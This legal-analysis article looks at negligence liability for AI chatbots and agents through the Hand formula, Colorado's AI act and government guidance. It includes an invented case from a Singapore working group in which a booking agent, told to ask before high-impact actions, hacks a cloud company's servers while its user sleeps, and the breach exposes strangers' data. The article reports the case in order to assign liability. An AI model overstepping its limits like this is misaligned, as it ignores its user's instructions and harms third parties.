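In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly, a figure the firm calls the "hallucination rate".

The 59 percent figure leaves out every question the model got right, so it is not the share of all questions that a chatbot built on Astra would answer falsely. If a model can answer 80 percent of customers' questions and guesses wrong on 59 percent of the rest, it gives false answers to about 12 percent of all questions. If it can answer 99 percent, that share falls to about 0.6 percent.

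An airline's customers ask different questions from the ones in the test. A well-built chatbot is given the airline's policies when it answers, which should make it more accurate unless the policies are out of date or contradict each other. The airline may also block some subjects or pass them to staff.

The figure still matters legally because it puts deployers on notice that this model often answers when it should decline for lack of information. An airline that uses the model should expect false statements wherever its written policies don't cover a question. The airline has to read a sample of its own chats to estimate how many.

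### The Hand formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed a test for how much care is enough. The US appeals case concerned a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Under Hand's test, a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

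In this invented example, an airline's chatbot handles 100,000 chats a year and makes a false statement about policy in 0.5 percent of them, or 500. Customers rely on 10 percent of those statements, or 50, and lose $400 each time. The expected loss is $20,000 a year. A check that compares the chatbot's answers with current policy costs $8,000 a year and prevents 80 percent of the loss, or $16,000. An airline that knew these figures and skipped the check would be negligent under the formula.

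The cost of the check should be compared with the $16,000 it saves, because losses it doesn't prevent are not part of its benefit. The formula also limits a deployer's duty. After the first check, $4,000 of expected loss remains, so the airline would not be negligent for refusing to buy a second check at $8,000.

The check pays for itself only if the chatbot's error rate is above 0.25 percent, and the airline can only estimate that rate. If staff read 1,000 chats and find five false statements, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.2 percent, so the check might not pay for itself. If they read 5,000 and find 25, the range narrows to about 0.3 to 0.7 percent, and the check is worth buying even at the low end. Reading 5,000 chats at a minute each takes one person about two weeks.

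Without liability, the customers bear the whole $20,000 and the airline has little financial reason to spend $8,000. Business Law Today cites an estimate that chatbots save organizations about $0.70 per interaction. At that rate, the airline would save $70,000 a year here, which is more than enough to cover the $8,000.

Liability may still be too weak an incentive when each loss is small. Moffatt waited 15 months for $812. If only five of the 50 customers in the example pursued their claims, the airline would pay about $2,000 a year and save money by skipping the check. Regulators can correct this by acting on behalf of everyone affected. An airline can also honor what its chatbot told a customer. With the check in place, that would cost about $4,000 a year.

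Courts often ask less formally what a reasonable business would have done, and a Canadian court does not have to use an American judge's formula. The formula is also much harder to apply when the possible loss is someone's life. But applying it requires both sides to name a particular precaution and say what it would have cost.

### Who can prevent the error most cheaply

The same arithmetic helps decide who should take the precaution. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 companies use the same model and each needs the $8,000 check, for a total of $8 million a year. If the developer could train the model to admit ignorance just as reliably for $1 million, it should do so.

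A developer cannot train a model to reflect one airline's ban on refunds after travel, or any later change to that rule. The airline can prevent this particular error at the lowest cost because it knows its own policies, chooses which questions the chatbot may answer and can read the chats.

Customers cannot tell a false answer from a true one without looking up the policy themselves. If all 100,000 customers took two minutes to do so, they would spend more than 3,300 hours to avoid a $20,000 loss, saving about $6 an hour. That supports the tribunal's view that Moffatt did not have to double-check. A customer who saw the chatbot contradict itself in the same conversation would have less excuse for not checking.

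### An agent that hacks a server at midnight

Responsibility is harder to assign when a system acts for its user and harms a stranger. The Singapore group worked through an invented case in which a company sells a personal assistant agent with a disclaimer that it may take unexpected actions. Alice, a customer, tells her agent to ask before it does anything sensitive or high-impact. She then tells it to sign up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight.

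The agent needs a document with Alice's details, but the cloud company that stores it is down for maintenance. The agent reasons that Alice is asleep and the class may fill up, so it hacks the company's servers. The hack disrupts the company's service and exposes other customers' data, which criminals use to steal some of their identities.

IMDA lists what each party could have done. The model's developer could have trained it to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts, and disclosed the remaining gaps. The company that built the assistant could have tested it for such behavior and limited its access. Alice could have watched the assistant work, although constant supervision would defeat its purpose.

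The victims would still face difficulties at every stage of a negligence claim:

1. A court might find the assistant's maker too distant from them to owe them a duty, since otherwise it would owe one to the whole world.
2. Everyone involved may have taken reasonable care.
3. The victims would have to prove which party's failure caused the hack, and an agent's written reasoning is not always a faithful account of why it acted.
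4. Hacking may be too remote from the ordinary risks of a booking assistant.

A known weakness would change several of these answers. If the developer had warned that the model sometimes works around obstacles when it cannot reach the user, the hack would be an extreme form of a documented behavior, and the agent's maker would have had a specific reason to test for it. A general disclaimer about "unexpected actions" would then look inadequate, because the maker could have told customers what to expect or, better, made the agent stop when it could not get approval.

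Most of the group thought that existing law could handle many cases involving agents, though claimants would struggle with the cost and technical difficulty of proof. Some members favored strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its system causes even if it took care. Victims would not have to trace the fault through several companies' software. Others worried that this would deter useful products and make users careless. The paper mentions several compromises, such as limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or capping the amount a company pays.

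Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, a security writer and a data scientist whose essay Heaton summarizes, propose a simpler rule. The law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it, so that a company answers for its software as it would for human writers. The company could then no longer excuse itself by saying that the AI made the mistake. A court would still have to decide what standard of conduct applies to software, because employers are generally liable for an employee's *wrongful* acts. The Singapore group also briefly considered agency law, but concentrated on contract and negligence.

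### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required deployers to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the governor signed a replacement on May 14.

The new act covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about a person's education, job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential public services. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, but Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the January date on November 20.

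Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), developers must tell deployers about a system's known limitations, including when it should not be used. Deployers must disclose that they use such a system. If a decision goes against someone, they must explain the system's role within 30 days and, on request, offer human review where commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the system's material limitations and must not simply default to its output.

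The act does not explicitly require a deployer to redesign its workflow around a limitation the developer has disclosed. In this respect it requires less than Article 26 of the EU act. The disclosure could still matter in a discrimination lawsuit, because the act divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. An employer that had read of a bias and done nothing would have trouble blaming the developer. Under the act, using an automated system is also no defense to liability under other laws.

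Air Canada's chatbot would fall outside the act because travel is not on its list. The act also exempts chatbots that only provide information, as long as nobody markets or intends them for the listed decisions and a usage policy forbids such use.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act's disclosure rules and consumer rights. Crenshaw (2026) reports in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, that the attorney general plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The Chamber objects that this promise is not binding and asks for at least 12 months after the final rules appear. Companies need time to build a review process, but a developer should not need a year to pass on a list of limitations it already has.

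### The incentive not to look

Like the EU duty to suspend a risky system, negligence law can discourage a company from testing, because the results may become evidence against it. Colorado's act creates a mild version of this problem. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, if correction is possible, but need not do so if the company violated the act knowingly.

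Constructive knowledge is the main legal answer to a claim of ignorance. A company that never read its chatbot's conversations gains little by saying it didn't know about a problem if ordinary care would have revealed it. In the invented example, ignorance also costs the airline money if customers enforce their claims, because it pays $20,000 a year instead of $12,000 for the check and the remaining losses.

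This reply works for weaknesses that ordinary testing would find. It is less convincing for obscure ones that only a careful company might discover. That company then has actual knowledge and must act, while an average company can say that no reasonable business would have found the problem. Courts can reduce the careful company's disadvantage by counting its testing in its favor when it acted on the results.

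Strict liability would remove a company's incentive to avoid looking for weaknesses in its AI system, because the company would pay for accidents whether or not it knew about the weaknesses. Some of the Singapore lawyers objected that strict liability would treat companies that invest in testing the same as those that don't. That is true of any single accident, but a company that tests well should have fewer accidents to pay for.

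### Whether deployers' duties excuse developers

Another objection is that placing more legal duties on deployers lets developers do less. A developer could publish a long list of weaknesses, advise customers to test everything and blame them for every later harm. IMDA describes the eventual result, in which each company in the chain disclaims responsibility and the end user bears the risk.

The objection is partly right. Where courts divide one sum between several parties, increasing the deployer's share reduces the developer's. Deployers could in theory demand better models or terms, but a small clinic cannot negotiate with OpenAI.

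One party can be liable even when another is also at fault. In *Benavides*, the jury put two-thirds of the responsibility on the driver and still held Tesla liable for the rest. Colorado's act voids contract terms that shift the cost of a party's own unlawful discrimination onto the other party. It protects developers when a deployer uses a system in a way the developer did not intend, document or market, which is reasonable if the developer was honest about the intended uses. A developer that advertises a hiring tool could not escape liability by writing "not for hiring" in the manual.

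A warning should therefore reduce a developer's responsibility only when it is specific enough to act on and the developer had no reasonable way to fix the weakness. For example, a deployer can act on a warning that the model invents policies when its documents don't cover a question, but not on a warning that the model "may make mistakes." If retraining could cheaply remove the fault, the developer should still bear part of the loss, just as a machine's designer should not rely on a warning when a guard is feasible.

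### How guidance becomes evidence

Government guidance can influence a negligence case even when it is not legally binding. A claimant could use it to show that a risk was publicly known by a certain date and that experts considered a particular precaution practical, and then ask why the deployer had not taken that precaution.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, provide an example. They work at the Gradient Institute, a research organization, and wrote the report for Australia's industry department, which published it in August. It sorts systems of interacting agents into three tiers and identifies who is able to act on each risk:

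| Tier | Who governs the agents | An airline's version (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organization controls all of them | A chatbot passes refund requests to the airline's own payment agent |
| Federated governance | Several organizations share agreed rules | The airline's agent sells seats on a travel marketplace |
| Open environments | No central authority | The airline's agent deals with unknown customers' agents online |

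An airline in the first tier can change every agent involved, so it could hardly argue that a failure between its chatbot and its payment agent was beyond its control. An airline in the open tier cannot fix a stranger's agent, but it still decides whether to deploy there and what its own agent may agree to. The report advises organizations to identify their tier before making that decision. A court could reasonably expect an airline in the open tier to cap the refunds its agent can promise.

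The report has limited authority because the government does not guarantee its accuracy and commits to nothing by publishing it. The report also focuses on interactions between agents, so it would have little bearing on a single chatbot that misstates a fare. A court would probably give more weight to guidance that names a specific precaution, especially if other companies in the industry had adopted it.

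Following common practice is not a complete defense either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios that could have received weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but radios were cheap, and Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could apply the same reasoning to airlines if they all left their chatbots unchecked.
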